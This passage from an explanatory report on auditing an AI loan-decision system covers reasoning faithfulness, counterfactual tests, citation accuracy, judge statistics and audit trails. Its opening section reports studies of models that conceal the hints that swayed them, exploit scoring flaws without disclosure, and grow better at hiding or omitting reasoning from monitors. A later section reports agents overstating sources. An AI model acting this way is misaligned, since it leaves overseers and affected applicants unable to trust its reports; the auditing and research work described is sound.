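Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested such reasoning in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions twice, once without a hint and once with a hint that pointed to a particular answer. The six kinds of hint included a remark that a professor favoured the answer and an answer hidden in the question's formatting code. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had almost certainly influenced it, so the researchers checked whether the model had acknowledged the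 hint in its reasoning. They also corrected for switches that would have happened by chance.

When a hint in the prompt led the models to change their answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. For hints that raised safety concerns, such as a message offering an answer obtained through unauthorised access, the averages were 20% and 29%. Claude's reasoning was longer on average when it left out the hint, so brevity does not explain the omissions. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained models on tasks where a flaw in the scoring let them earn points for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in under 2% of cases.

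These are early 2025 models, and a hint is an easy shortcut that a model can use without writing anything down. On harder tasks, a model may need to write out its steps to get the answer, so the text must include at least some of the reasoning that produced it. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a later evaluation of frontier models, found that monitors that read the reasoning did better than those that saw only the model's actions, and that longer reasoning usually revealed more. It judged the models to be generally, but not perfectly, monitorable.

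Newer models can do more without writing it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2026, reports that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

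Researchers have measured how hard a maths problem a model can solve without written working. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems of about six minutes. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by another group, used a wider set of tasks and estimated that the task length at which the model succeeds half the time is probably 15 to 40 minutes. Its full range is wide, from 8 minutes to an hour, because the model solved nearly every task in the test. Using data up to April 2026, the same group had predicted that models might pass seven minutes by 2028.

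The AISI researchers also told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The experiment tested what models can do when instructed, and did not measure how often they leave things out in ordinary use.

OpenAI's findings on how well models control their written reasoning changed within the year. In March 2026, it reported that models had surprisingly little control, and that further training after the initial stage quickly reduced that control. It later found that GPT-6 Astra controlled its reasoning better than GPT-5.6 Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. It found no evidence that Astra hid messages inside innocent-looking text.

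OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, examines what affects how well a model reasons without writing and how well it controls what it writes. Reasoning without writing improved as models got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and training on text written by other models could each increase control over the text. Wang and colleagues call their measures of both abilities imperfect proxies, but expect that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

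The trend towards less revealing reasoning may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. They tried it on three models that had shown this trend, and monitoring improved in all three. However, reasoning can predict an answer without containing its real cause. A model that always writes "high repayments" before recommending refusal would be predictable even if it had based the decision on postcode.

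The maths results give the lender reason for caution. If a model can solve a maths problem that would take a student 40 minutes, and do so without writing out any steps, it may also be able to assess a loan application that might take an officer ten minutes without writing anything. This is an inference, because maths problems and loan files are different tasks. But if nothing forces the model to write down what drove its recommendation, the auditor should treat its written reasoning as a lead to test. If the text mentions postcode, that would be worth investigating, but leaving it out would be only weak evidence that postcode played no part.

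Researchers are also trying to read a model's internal activity directly. Jack Lindsey, in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. The text these tools produce is itself an explanation, so the auditor would have to test it too. The lender also has no access to the internal activity of its provider's model.

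### Tests an auditor can run

The auditor can test an explanation by changing the application and running it again, without examining the model's internals. This requires the same model version, prompt and policy used on the decision date, and several runs of each application. The altered applications should look real, so that the model is less likely to detect a test.

Suppose a letter gives repayments of €900 on an income of €2,000 as the reason for refusal, and the system recommends refusal in 19 of 20 runs. The auditor lowers the repayments to €780, or 39% of income, in both the form and the credit file. If the system now recommends refusal in only two of 20 runs, the stated reason is well supported. If it still recommends refusal in 18, something other than the stated reason is enough to produce that result.

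That second result does not prove that the stated reason is false. High repayments and six missed payments may each be enough for a refusal, so removing only one would not change the decision. The auditor should then remove both. If that leads to approval, the letter was true but incomplete. A counterfactual needs a stricter test because it specifies a particular result. If the applicant was told that two fewer missed payments would lead to approval, the auditor removes exactly two and changes nothing else.

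The auditor also changes facts that the letter does not mention. This test matters more for detecting discrimination, because a lender that decides by postcode will not mention the postcode. Suppose the auditor submits 200 pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode. The system makes the same recommendation for both applications in 184 pairs. It refuses only the applicant from the poorer district in 14 pairs, and only the one from the richer district in two. If postcode made no difference, either applicant would be equally likely to be the one refused in each of these 16 pairs, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time. The auditor can therefore report that postcode influences the recommendation.

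The Anthropic experiment is a version of this test, and the auditor can copy it by adding a line such as "The branch manager would prefer to refuse" to some files and checking which recommendations change. If the letters for those applications give repayments as the reason, they are unfaithful. The test works only for factors the auditor thinks of. A model could infer an applicant's background from their name, employer or spelling, and a test that changes only the postcode would miss this.

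The auditor also repeats the same request unchanged. If all 20 runs end in refusal, but the drafts give repayments as the reason twelve times, short employment five times and low income three times, the system may be choosing among plausible reasons, and the applicant would have received whichever one came up. Inconsistent reasons are stronger evidence against an explanation than consistent reasons are for it, because a model can give the same false reason every time. Even 20 identical results are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a different result in up to 14% of runs.

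| Test | Result that counts against the explanation | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Change the named factor | The recommendation stays the same | Whether unnamed factors also mattered |
| Make the change promised in a counterfactual | The system still recommends refusal | Whether the officer would have agreed |
| Change an unnamed factor | The recommendation changes | Factors that the auditor did not try |
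| Repeat the request | The reasons vary | Whether a consistent reason is true |

These tests take several runs per letter, so the auditor will use a sample. If 100 randomly chosen refusal letters all pass the test of their named factor, up to 3% of the 12,000 letters (about 350) could still fail it.

None of this covers the loan officer, who makes the final decision. The auditor could test whether officers contribute anything to that decision by giving them past files with some of the recommendations reversed. If they sign the reversed recommendations as readily as the original ones, the statement that "a loan officer decided" is only formally true.

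### The case for models simple enough to read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that the effort to explain black box models is often misplaced. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argues that organisations should make high-stakes decisions with models that people can read directly, such as a short list of rules or a points table.

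Rudin argues that a separate explanation cannot match a complex model everywhere, because if it did, the organisation could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in the other 10%, which at the lender would be 1,200 refusals a quarter. Rudin also finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the data are structured and the features meaningful. For example, a list of three rules, based on age, sex and previous offences, predicts reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. If a readable model is equally accurate, the organisation gains nothing by using one that it has to explain afterwards. Rudin proposes that organisations should not use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs as well. A milder version would require anyone who sells a black box to report how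 accurate the readable alternatives are.

The empirical step does not hold for all data, because simple models do badly on images and free text, such as an applicant's letter about a divorce or a new job. But the lender could divide the work. The language model could extract facts from the documents into a table that an officer checks, a points table could make the recommendation, and the language model could then draft the letter to the applicant. The officer and the applicant would be able to see a mistake in extraction.

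If the readable model got just 0.5% more decisions wrong, it would make 200 more errors a quarter, and some of those would be loans to people who could not repay them. The lender can measure the difference in accuracy by running both models on past applications, and an auditor should ask whether it did so. Lenders also worry that applicants will manipulate a model they can read. That is a real problem if points depend on something easy to fake, but much less of one if applicants earn them by paying down debt.

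Readable models do not necessarily help people notice mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people were given models that predicted apartment prices. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. A readable model can also discriminate, for example by deducting points for certain postcodes.

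The auditor could at least see the deduction. Rudin's case is strong for credit decisions, where most of the data are already in a table, and it also weakens the verification argument. If the lender published its points table, refused applicants could add up their own points and check the reason in their letters. They would still have to trust that the lender uses the published table, but the auditor can check this by recalculating a random sample of decisions.

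## References: whether the cited sources exist and support the output

The lender's policy requires each refusal letter to cite a clause for every reason it gives. The applicant and the auditor can then look up the clause, but this helps only if the clause exists, was in force at the time and supports what the letter says. Which mistakes are likely depends largely on how the system finds its sources.

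### How a system comes to cite

A model that cites from memory writes references the same way it writes any other text, by producing words that are likely to come next. It can therefore cite a clause or court case that looks real but doesn't exist. For example, a model without access to the lender's policy might cite "clause 7.3" because many lending policies have one.

The lender's system retrieves documents before it answers, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. A search selects passages from the policy, the software adds them to the prompt, and the model writes the letter and its references together. This makes invented sources much rarer, but the search can return the wrong passage or an outdated one. The model can also misread a passage, attach it to the wrong sentence, or ignore it and answer from its training data. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites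 a 2025 study in which legal research tools that retrieve documents still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%.

A system can also write its answer first and then search for sources to cite. These sources usually exist and may well support the text, but they cannot have influenced it. This method also makes one-sided references more likely, because a search for support can miss a clause that contradicts the answer.

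*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) compared three ways of using the same model to report the magnetic structure of 18 materials: from memory, from the abstracts returned by one search, and as an agent that searched repeatedly and read papers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's references scored 0.425 from memory, 0.812 with one search and 0.867 as an agent, though the difference between the last two was within the margin of uncertainty. When the model cited a real paper with an abstract, the abstract contradicted the claim 17% of the time from memory, 5% with one search and 7% as an agent. Checking only that the cited papers existed would not have caught these contradictions.

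Systems that combine several models can lose or corrupt references when one model passes text to another. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) sorted such mistakes in three research systems into four types in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*: stating something that no input supports, using material that arrived without a source, dropping the reference, and keeping only some of the references needed. Components that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in at most 15% of sampled sentences, while one that summarised all the results of a search together made them in 62%. If the lender's system condensed several policy passages into notes before drafting, the auditor should check those notes first.

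### Four questions in order

Suppose the lender's credit committee withdrew clause 4.2 on 3 October. Its replacement, clause 4.6, raised the limit on existing repayments from 40% to 45% of income. On 3 November, the lender refuses an applicant whose repayments take up 43% of their income, and the refusal letter cites clause 4.2. The auditor asks four questions about the reference.

| Question | How to check | Result for this letter |
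|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the clause number in all past and present editions | Yes |
| Is it the version in force? | Compare the clause's dates with the decision date | No, the lender withdrew it a month earlier |
| Does it support the statement? | Read the clause next to the letter | Yes, 43% is above the old limit |
| Did the system rely on it? | Change or remove the clause and rerun the application | Yes, if the recommendation changes |

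Checking only whether the cited clause exists and supports the refusal would pass this letter, even though the applicant was within the current limit. If the committee had instead lowered the limit to 35%, the refusal would have been right and only the reference wrong. The letter breaches the criterion that a cited clause must be in force on the decision date in both cases, but the applicant needs a new decision only in the first.

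Asking the questions in this order saves work, because a computer can answer the first two for all 12,000 refusals by matching clause numbers and dates. The third requires someone to read the clause, and the fourth requires repeated runs. The auditor should still ask the last two when a clause is out of date, because the answers help find the cause. If the old clause supports the letter and led to the recommendation, the model used its source correctly and the lender failed to update the passages the model searches. In that case, every letter since 3 October that cites clause 4.2 has the same fault. If a quarter of refusals concern repayments, that is about 1,000 letters in a month.

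### Existence and version

At the lender, a fixed rule can confirm that a cited clause exists. Confirming that a cited web page existed is harder because real pages disappear. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested the web addresses cited by ten older models and research agents. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% did not open. For 3% to 13% of all cited addresses, the researchers also found no old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. These addresses probably never existed, though some may have been real pages that the archive missed.

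When three newer models could use a tool that ran the same check, the share of addresses that did not open fell below 1%. A smaller model used the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. An auditor who is told that a system "checks its references" should therefore find out what the system does when a check fails.

Courts have documented many invented sources. In 2023, a New York judge sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, maintains a database of court decisions about filings with hallucinated content, typically fake citations. It listed 2,184 cases after its 10 October 2026 update, including 1,492 in the United States, according to the company Vaquill. Most involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

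The figure is not an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI. It leaves out fake citations that no court discussed and includes some cases where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. As Pfefferkorn describes it, Charlotin's classification covers fabricated cases, real cases that are misquoted or misrepresented, and cases that a later court has overturned.

To check the version, the auditor needs the start and end dates of every clause. Clause 4.2 will look invented if the lender keeps only its current policy, and valid if the lender keeps every edition without dates.

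There is little published evidence on how well models choose the current finding over an outdated one. Sun and Peng tested this on only three materials, whose accepted structures had been revised by later research. An answer scored 1 if it gave the current finding more confidence than the old one, 0.5 if it reported only the current one, and 0 otherwise. The average scores were 0.33 from memory, 0.69 with one search and 0.64 for the agent. More searching did not clearly help, perhaps because it also finds more old papers.

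The lender's task is easier because its committee decides which clause is in force. The lender can remove withdrawn clauses from the passages the system searches. The auditor can test this by submitting a fictitious application with repayments of 43% the day after the limit rises to 45%.

### Citation recall and precision

A source supports a statement if a fair reading of the source shows the statement to be true. Two measures summarise support across a letter or a whole set of letters:

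citation recall = statements fully supported by their references ÷ all statements that need support

citation precision = references that support their statement ÷ all references

Suppose a refusal letter makes ten factual statements and contains 12 references. The references fully support eight of the statements, so recall is 8/10 = 0.8. Nine of the references support the statement they accompany, so precision is 9/12 = 0.75. The table compares this letter with two extreme ones. Its last column gives F₁, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low when either is low.

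| Letter | Statements supported | References that support | Recall | Precision | F₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 8 of 10 | 9 of 12 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Cites four clauses for every statement | 10 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Contains a single, correct reference | 1 of 10 | 1 of 1 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.18 |

Every statement in the second letter is supported, but the applicant has to read four clauses to find the relevant one. The third letter contains no wrong references but leaves nine statements unsupported. A provider could make either letter look perfect by reporting only one of the two measures.

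Some statements need two sources. "Your repayments take up 45% of your income, above our limit of 40%" needs the credit file for the first figure and the policy for the second, because neither supports the whole sentence alone. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) counts both references as supporting in such cases, so that combining sources does not lower a system's citation precision.

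Both measures treat all statements alike. A letter could correctly cite sources for the loan amount, the application date and the applicant's employer, but none that supports the reason for refusal. The auditor should therefore report recall for the reasons separately. Neither measure accounts for the version of a source, so clause 4.2 still counts as a supporting reference after it is withdrawn.

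### What studies have measured

In early 2023, Liu and colleagues audited four search engines that wrote answers with references. They sent each engine 1,450 queries, and 34 people judged the answers. On average, references fully supported 51.5% of sentences, and 74.5% of references supported the sentence they were attached to. Answers that people found more helpful often had less accurate references. The researchers suggest that engines copying closely from web pages cited more accurately but answered the question less well.

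*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a pipeline called SourceCheckup and a test of seven models on 800 medical questions, with 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one unsupported statement. If unsupported statements occurred at random and each response had five statements, about 83% of responses would contain one. The errors therefore seem to cluster in certain responses, so an auditor should sample whole responses as well as individual references.

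For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed answers about news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. The press release (EBU, 2025) reports significant issues of some kind in 45% of answers and serious sourcing problems, including missing, misleading and incorrect attributions, in 31%. The full report gives a sourcing figure of 72% for Gemini and less than 25% for each of the others, so the 31% average is not representative of any of the four.

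The 2026 studies mostly concern research agents, which search many times before writing a long report. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models with 130 research questions. They checked whether each link opened and whether the page matched the claim's topic and supported its facts. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Link opens | Page is on topic | Page supports the facts |
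|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

The first two columns would reassure anyone who only clicked on the links. Allowing more searches lowered the scores for factual support. When the researchers raised the limit on search tool uses from two to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell from 79% to 17%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%.

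The scoring was strict. If several sentences came before a reference, the software treated the reference as covering all of them, and a fact the judge was uncertain about counted as unsupported. The results are not comparable with the 74.5% from 2023, so they do not show that references have become less accurate.

Newer models still overstate their sources. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) compared the main conclusions of reports from seven systems with all the evidence in the documents they cited. On one set of questions, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions were materially stronger than the evidence, compared with 51% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. The true shares may be lower, because a model made these judgements and, in a check of 73 claims, a human reader agreed with only 62% of those it had flagged. The lender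 would make the same mistake if its letter said the policy "requires" refusal when the clause says that officers "may" refuse.

Mistakes in figures often come from using the wrong part of a real record. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found 53 unsupported numbers in papers written by AI research agents. Of these, 47 were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and six could not be found there. Similarly, a refusal letter might say the applicant has repayments of €900 when those repayments are their spouse's. A program that searched the credit file for "900" would find the number and miss the mistake.

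### Whether the system relied on the source

A source can support a statement without having contributed to it. For example, a model asked for the capital of Germany and given a document that names Berlin may answer from its training, then cite the document because it matches the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation. Under the paper's definition, a reference is faithful only if the model retrieved the document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally affected the statement. The last condition is similar to the one for a faithful explanation.

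They derive two tests. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its statement or reach the same statement in another way. If someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer stays the same, its references should too.

Wallat and colleagues ran the second test on Command R+, a model trained to cite sources. They took short phrases for which the model had cited a source, such as "Emperor penguin", and added each one without context to a different document. When they asked the question again, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if it was a random one, 57% if the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The added phrase gave no evidence for the answer, so the model was probably matching words.

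These percentages describe documents altered to attract a citation. They do not mean that 57% of the model's ordinary references are unfaithful, although the paper's abstract could be read that way. The experiment also tested only one model, which is now old.

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked inside Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. They ran each question with a relevant document and again with an irrelevant one, then swapped internal signals between the runs to find out what controlled the decision to cite. Much depended on whether the same name appeared in the question and the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the most decisive factors, so the decision to cite may run separately from the process that produces the answer. They argue that nobody can establish faithfulness from inputs and outputs alone.

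Rerunning an application, as in the tests of explanations, can still provide evidence that the system did not rely on a source it cited. Suppose the lender refused an applicant with repayments of 45% in September, when clause 4.2 was in force. The auditor needs the passages the system retrieved that day, which should be in the audit trail, and then runs each version about 20 times.

| Change to the retrieved passages | Usual result | Likely meaning |
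|---|---|---|
| Remove clause 4.2 | The system no longer recommends refusal | It relied on the clause |
| Remove clause 4.2 | It still recommends refusal and cites the clause | It takes the rule from elsewhere, such as the prompt |
| Remove clause 4.2 | It still recommends refusal but cites another clause | Clause 4.2 was not necessary for the result |
| Raise the limit in clause 4.2 to 50% | It still recommends refusal and cites the clause | The figure in the clause did not drive the result |
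| Add an unrelated clause that contains the words "40% of income" | It cites the unrelated clause | It matches words |

Changing the limit is usually a better test than removing the clause, because a missing clause can make the model behave unusually. If the recommendation does not change, the auditor should check whether another passage repeats the rule, since the model may have relied on both.

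For a single letter, an applicant might reasonably care only that the stated reason is true and that a valid clause supports it. Whether the system relied on that clause matters more when the policy changes. A system that takes the 40% limit from an old line in its prompt will keep refusing applicants at 43% after the committee raises the limit, and may cite the new clause when it does.

Records of which pages a system opened provide simpler evidence. Singha Roy and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the documents it cited, and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna worked mostly from short search extracts, which often leave out a source's caveats. When the researchers both supplied the full documents and told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet 5, a larger drop than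 either measure achieved alone.

### Using a model as the judge

Checking the first reference in each of the 12,000 refusal letters would take a person 600 hours at three minutes each. Most of the recent studies instead give a language model the statement and the source and ask whether the source supports the statement. An auditor who uses this method also has to measure the model's errors.

To check the judge, two people read a sample of references without seeing its answers, and a third settles disagreements. The SourceCheckup preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), reports 88% agreement between its pipeline and the consensus of three doctors. In Hirsch and colleagues' test of 50 sentences, the judge matched the human labels 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.62, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

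Agreement with the readers is a poor measure of the judge, just as overall accuracy was a poor measure of the lender's filter. Most references are sound, so a judge that accepts everything will usually agree with the readers. The auditor therefore needs both sensitivity (*q*₁), the share of supporting references that the judge accepts, and specificity (*q*₀), the share of non-supporting references that it rejects.

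Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use these rates to correct the judge's result. If *θ* is the true share of supporting references, the judge accepts a share *p* made up of correct and mistaken acceptances:

*p* = *q*₁*θ* + (1 − *q*₀)(1 − *θ*), and so *θ* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1)

Suppose people have read 200 supporting and 200 non-supporting references. The judge accepted 190 of the first group and rejected 160 of the second, so *q*₁ is 0.95 and *q*₀ is 0.80. It accepts 88% of the 12,000 references. The corrected share is (0.88 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 90.7%, which gives these estimates:

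| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference supports | 10,336 | 544 | 10,880 |
| Reference does not support | 224 | 896 | 1,120 |
| Total | 10,560 | 1,440 | 12,000 |

The uncorrected result would have overstated the number of bad references by 320. With these two rates, the judge's figure understates the share of sound references when that share is above 80% and overstates it when the share is below 80%. If the judge accepted 65% of references, the corrected share would be 60%.

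The corrected rate is uncertain because 400 readings measure the judge's error rates only roughly. Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of 87% to 95%, or about four percentage points either side. If people had read 400 references chosen at random and found 90.7% of them sound, the margin would have been about 2.8 points. Using this judge to estimate the overall rate would therefore be worse than using none. The judge is still useful for finding individual mistakes, since people could read the 1,440 references it rejected and find about 896 bad ones.

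Prediction-powered inference makes better use of the judge. People read a random sample, and the auditor adjusts the judge's average for all 12,000 by the difference between their average and the judge's on that sample. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares the two methods. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) suggests using a judge only if the squared correlation between its answers and people's is at least 0.4, which makes each human reading worth about 1.5 readings without the judge. The lender's judge would just pass, at about 0.45, so the 400 readings would be worth about 600 and the margin would fall to roughly 2.3 points. Without correction, even a judge with a kappa of 0.81 produced false positives about 37% of the time.

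The choice of method depends on the sample. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can give biased results if the references people read differ from those under audit. Correcting for the judge's error rates still works if the sample has a different mix of good and bad references, so the auditor can use prepared bad references. However, this method assumes that the judge makes mistakes on prepared references as often as on real ones.

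That assumption can fail. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested a citation checker by pointing references at the wrong papers. In all three repetitions, the checker caught every altered reference and raised no false alarms on the untouched ones. Natural mistakes can be subtler. Sun and Peng's judge was wrong on 8 of 31 hard cases, most often because it accepted a specific claim when the abstract contained only a general one. The lender's auditor should therefore include letters that change "may refuse" to "must refuse", as well as letters that cite the clause on minimum age.

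A system can also check its own references, with mixed results. In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026), six systems received papers and judged how closely each one matched a research question. The systems claimed 38 near matches, and independent checks rejected 26 of them. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of those 26 but also rejected 3 of the 12 correct ones.

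Human readers make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that their labelling errors carry over into the judge's measured error rates, and then into the corrected result. In *Beyond fabrication*, two readers agreed on 94% of 48 claims, but when one of them relabelled 20 earlier claims without seeing the original labels, only 75% matched. The auditor should have some references read twice and report how often the readers disagreed, because the audit cannot show that the judge is more accurate than the labels used to test it.

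## Audit trails: what is recorded, by whom and for how long

Most tests of a guardrail, explanation or reference need records from the day of the decision, so the audit trail should include them. The auditor cannot rerun a refusal without the model version, prompt and policy passages that the system used, or judge whether a loan officer reviewed the file without knowing when the officer opened and signed it.

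### How a trail differs from similar records

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, by Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, defines an audit trail as a chronological, tamper-evident record that links technical events to the people responsible for them. A tamper-evident record lets someone who checks it detect later changes, but does not prevent them.

Engineers keep debugging logs to find and fix faults. Such a log might show that a request failed twice and took eleven seconds, but not who approved the prompt. Tools that track model training store settings, code versions and test scores in detail, but often not who approved a change or why.

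A model card is a document in which the provider describes a model's abilities, tests and limits at the time of release. A lender that uses the model may have changed its prompt five times since then, and the card would not show which prompt was in use when the lender refused a particular applicant.

A trail alone cannot establish the reason that an explanation gives for a decision. The lender's trail may show that the system retrieved clause 4.2 and recommended refusal seven seconds later, but this does not prove that the clause led to the recommendation. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that a trail verifies the sequence of events, while causation and responsibility remain matters of interpretation. The trail does give the auditor the settings needed for a rerun, which can test whether the clause made the difference.

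### What the records contain

The framework covers a model's whole life, from the choice of training data to the response to incidents. Software records technical events, such as a new deployment, a changed prompt, a request and its reply, or a draft that a guardrail holds. People record three kinds of decision:

- An **approval** authorises something. For example, the head of credit systems approves a new prompt for consumer loans.
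- A **waiver** allows a departure from a normal control, within set limits. The lender might let the new prompt go live before the usual filter tests, but only for 14 days.
- An **attestation** is a statement that someone vouches for, such as "The search covers only clauses in force."

Each record lists the decision's owner, reason, scope, conditions and supporting documents. If the filter tests are still missing on day 15, the auditor can report that the lender exceeded its own waiver. An attestation proves only that someone made the statement, so the auditor still has to check whether it was true.

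All events share a small set of core fields. The table fills them in for a prompt change at the lender.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Event identifier | 48213 |
| Timestamp | 20 October 2026, 08:02:11 UTC |
| System | Loan recommendation service |
| Actor | M. Jansen, credit systems |
| Event type | Configuration changed |
| Model, dataset and deployment identifiers | Model 3.1, policy index 12, consumer loans |
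| Details | Prompt 17 replaces prompt 16, under approval 48190 |
| Hashes | Codes calculated from this record and the one before it |
| Signature (optional) | Cryptographic proof of who wrote the record |

A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a text. Even a small change to the text produces a different code, so hashes help reveal later changes.

These fields help answer questions about a model or a deployment, but none of them identifies an individual decision, so the lender would have to add an application number to the details. Without one, it could tell which prompt was live on a given morning but would have to match drafts to letters by time. With about 600 decisions per working day, some of those matches would probably be wrong.

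The framework has three layers. In the capture layer, small pieces of code record events as they happen, and people enter their decisions through a form or command. The store layer only adds records and never overwrites them. The use layer lets an auditor check the records for changes, filter them by model or date, compare two versions and export a selection. The system can also log each export, so a later reviewer can see who exported which records.

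An industry or company can add its own rules to the core fields, such as requiring an approval before every deployment. The auditor could then search for deployments that no earlier approval covers. This search takes seconds if the records are structured and could take weeks if the approvals are in emails.

Ojewale and colleagues demonstrate part of this design with a small Python library and leave studies of how auditors use such trails to future work. The library shows that software can collect these records with few changes to existing code, but it does not show that audits improve. In the paper's example, a bank's assistant recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail records the versions, settings and approvals, but the bank still has to analyse its logs and interview staff to find out why the customer received that advice.

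### One refusal in eight records

The lender refused the applicant on 3 November under the withdrawn clause 4.2 instead of clause 4.6. When the applicant complains in February, an auditor would want the records listed in the table.

| Record | Content | Question that stays open without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Version 3.1, live since 12 October | Is the auditor testing the model that made the recommendation? |
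| Prompt version | Prompt 17, live since 20 October, with no repayment limit in it | Did the 40% limit come from the prompt? |
| Documents retrieved | 10:14:02, the credit file and clause 4.2, but not clause 4.6 | Did the system have the current limit? |
| Output | 10:14:09, a recommendation to refuse and a draft letter | Did the system recommend refusal, or did the officer decide alone? |
| Guardrail result | 10:14:10, filter version 8 checked the draft and released it | Did the filter check this draft? |
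| Human action | The officer opened the file at 10:31:15 and signed at 10:31:40, without edits | Did anyone have time to review the recommendation? |
| Letter sent | 16:05, the full text, identical to the draft | What did the lender tell the applicant? |
| Later configuration change | 10 November, an engineer removed withdrawn clauses from the search | Why does the system now approve the same application? |

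It appears from the records that nobody had removed clause 4.2 from the passages the system searches, so the system retrieved it and recommended refusal. The filter apparently released the draft because it mentioned neither health nor ethnicity, and the officer signed it after 25 seconds.

This shows only the order of events. To test the cause, the auditor can restore version 3.1 and prompt 17, then rerun the application with each clause.

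The later configuration change is easy to overlook because it happened after the decision. An auditor who tested only February's system would see it approve the application and might blame the officer for the refusal.

The trail also helps the lender find other people affected. Clause 4.2 remained in the search from 3 October to 10 November. At about 1,000 repayment refusals a month, about 1,250 letters may have relied on it. Only applicants with repayments above 40% and up to 45% of income exceeded the old limit but met the new one. If the records contain that percentage, the lender can find them with one search; otherwise it has to reopen all of the roughly 1,250 files.

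### How standards turn the duty into events

Article 12 of the AI Act requires automatic logs for certain purposes, but it doesn't list the events that systems like the lender's must record. Two draft standards would help providers write such a list. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) explains that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical specification, and the European one, prEN 18229-1, builds on it and maps its requirements to the Act. Once the European Commission cites such a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it meets the legal requirements it covers.

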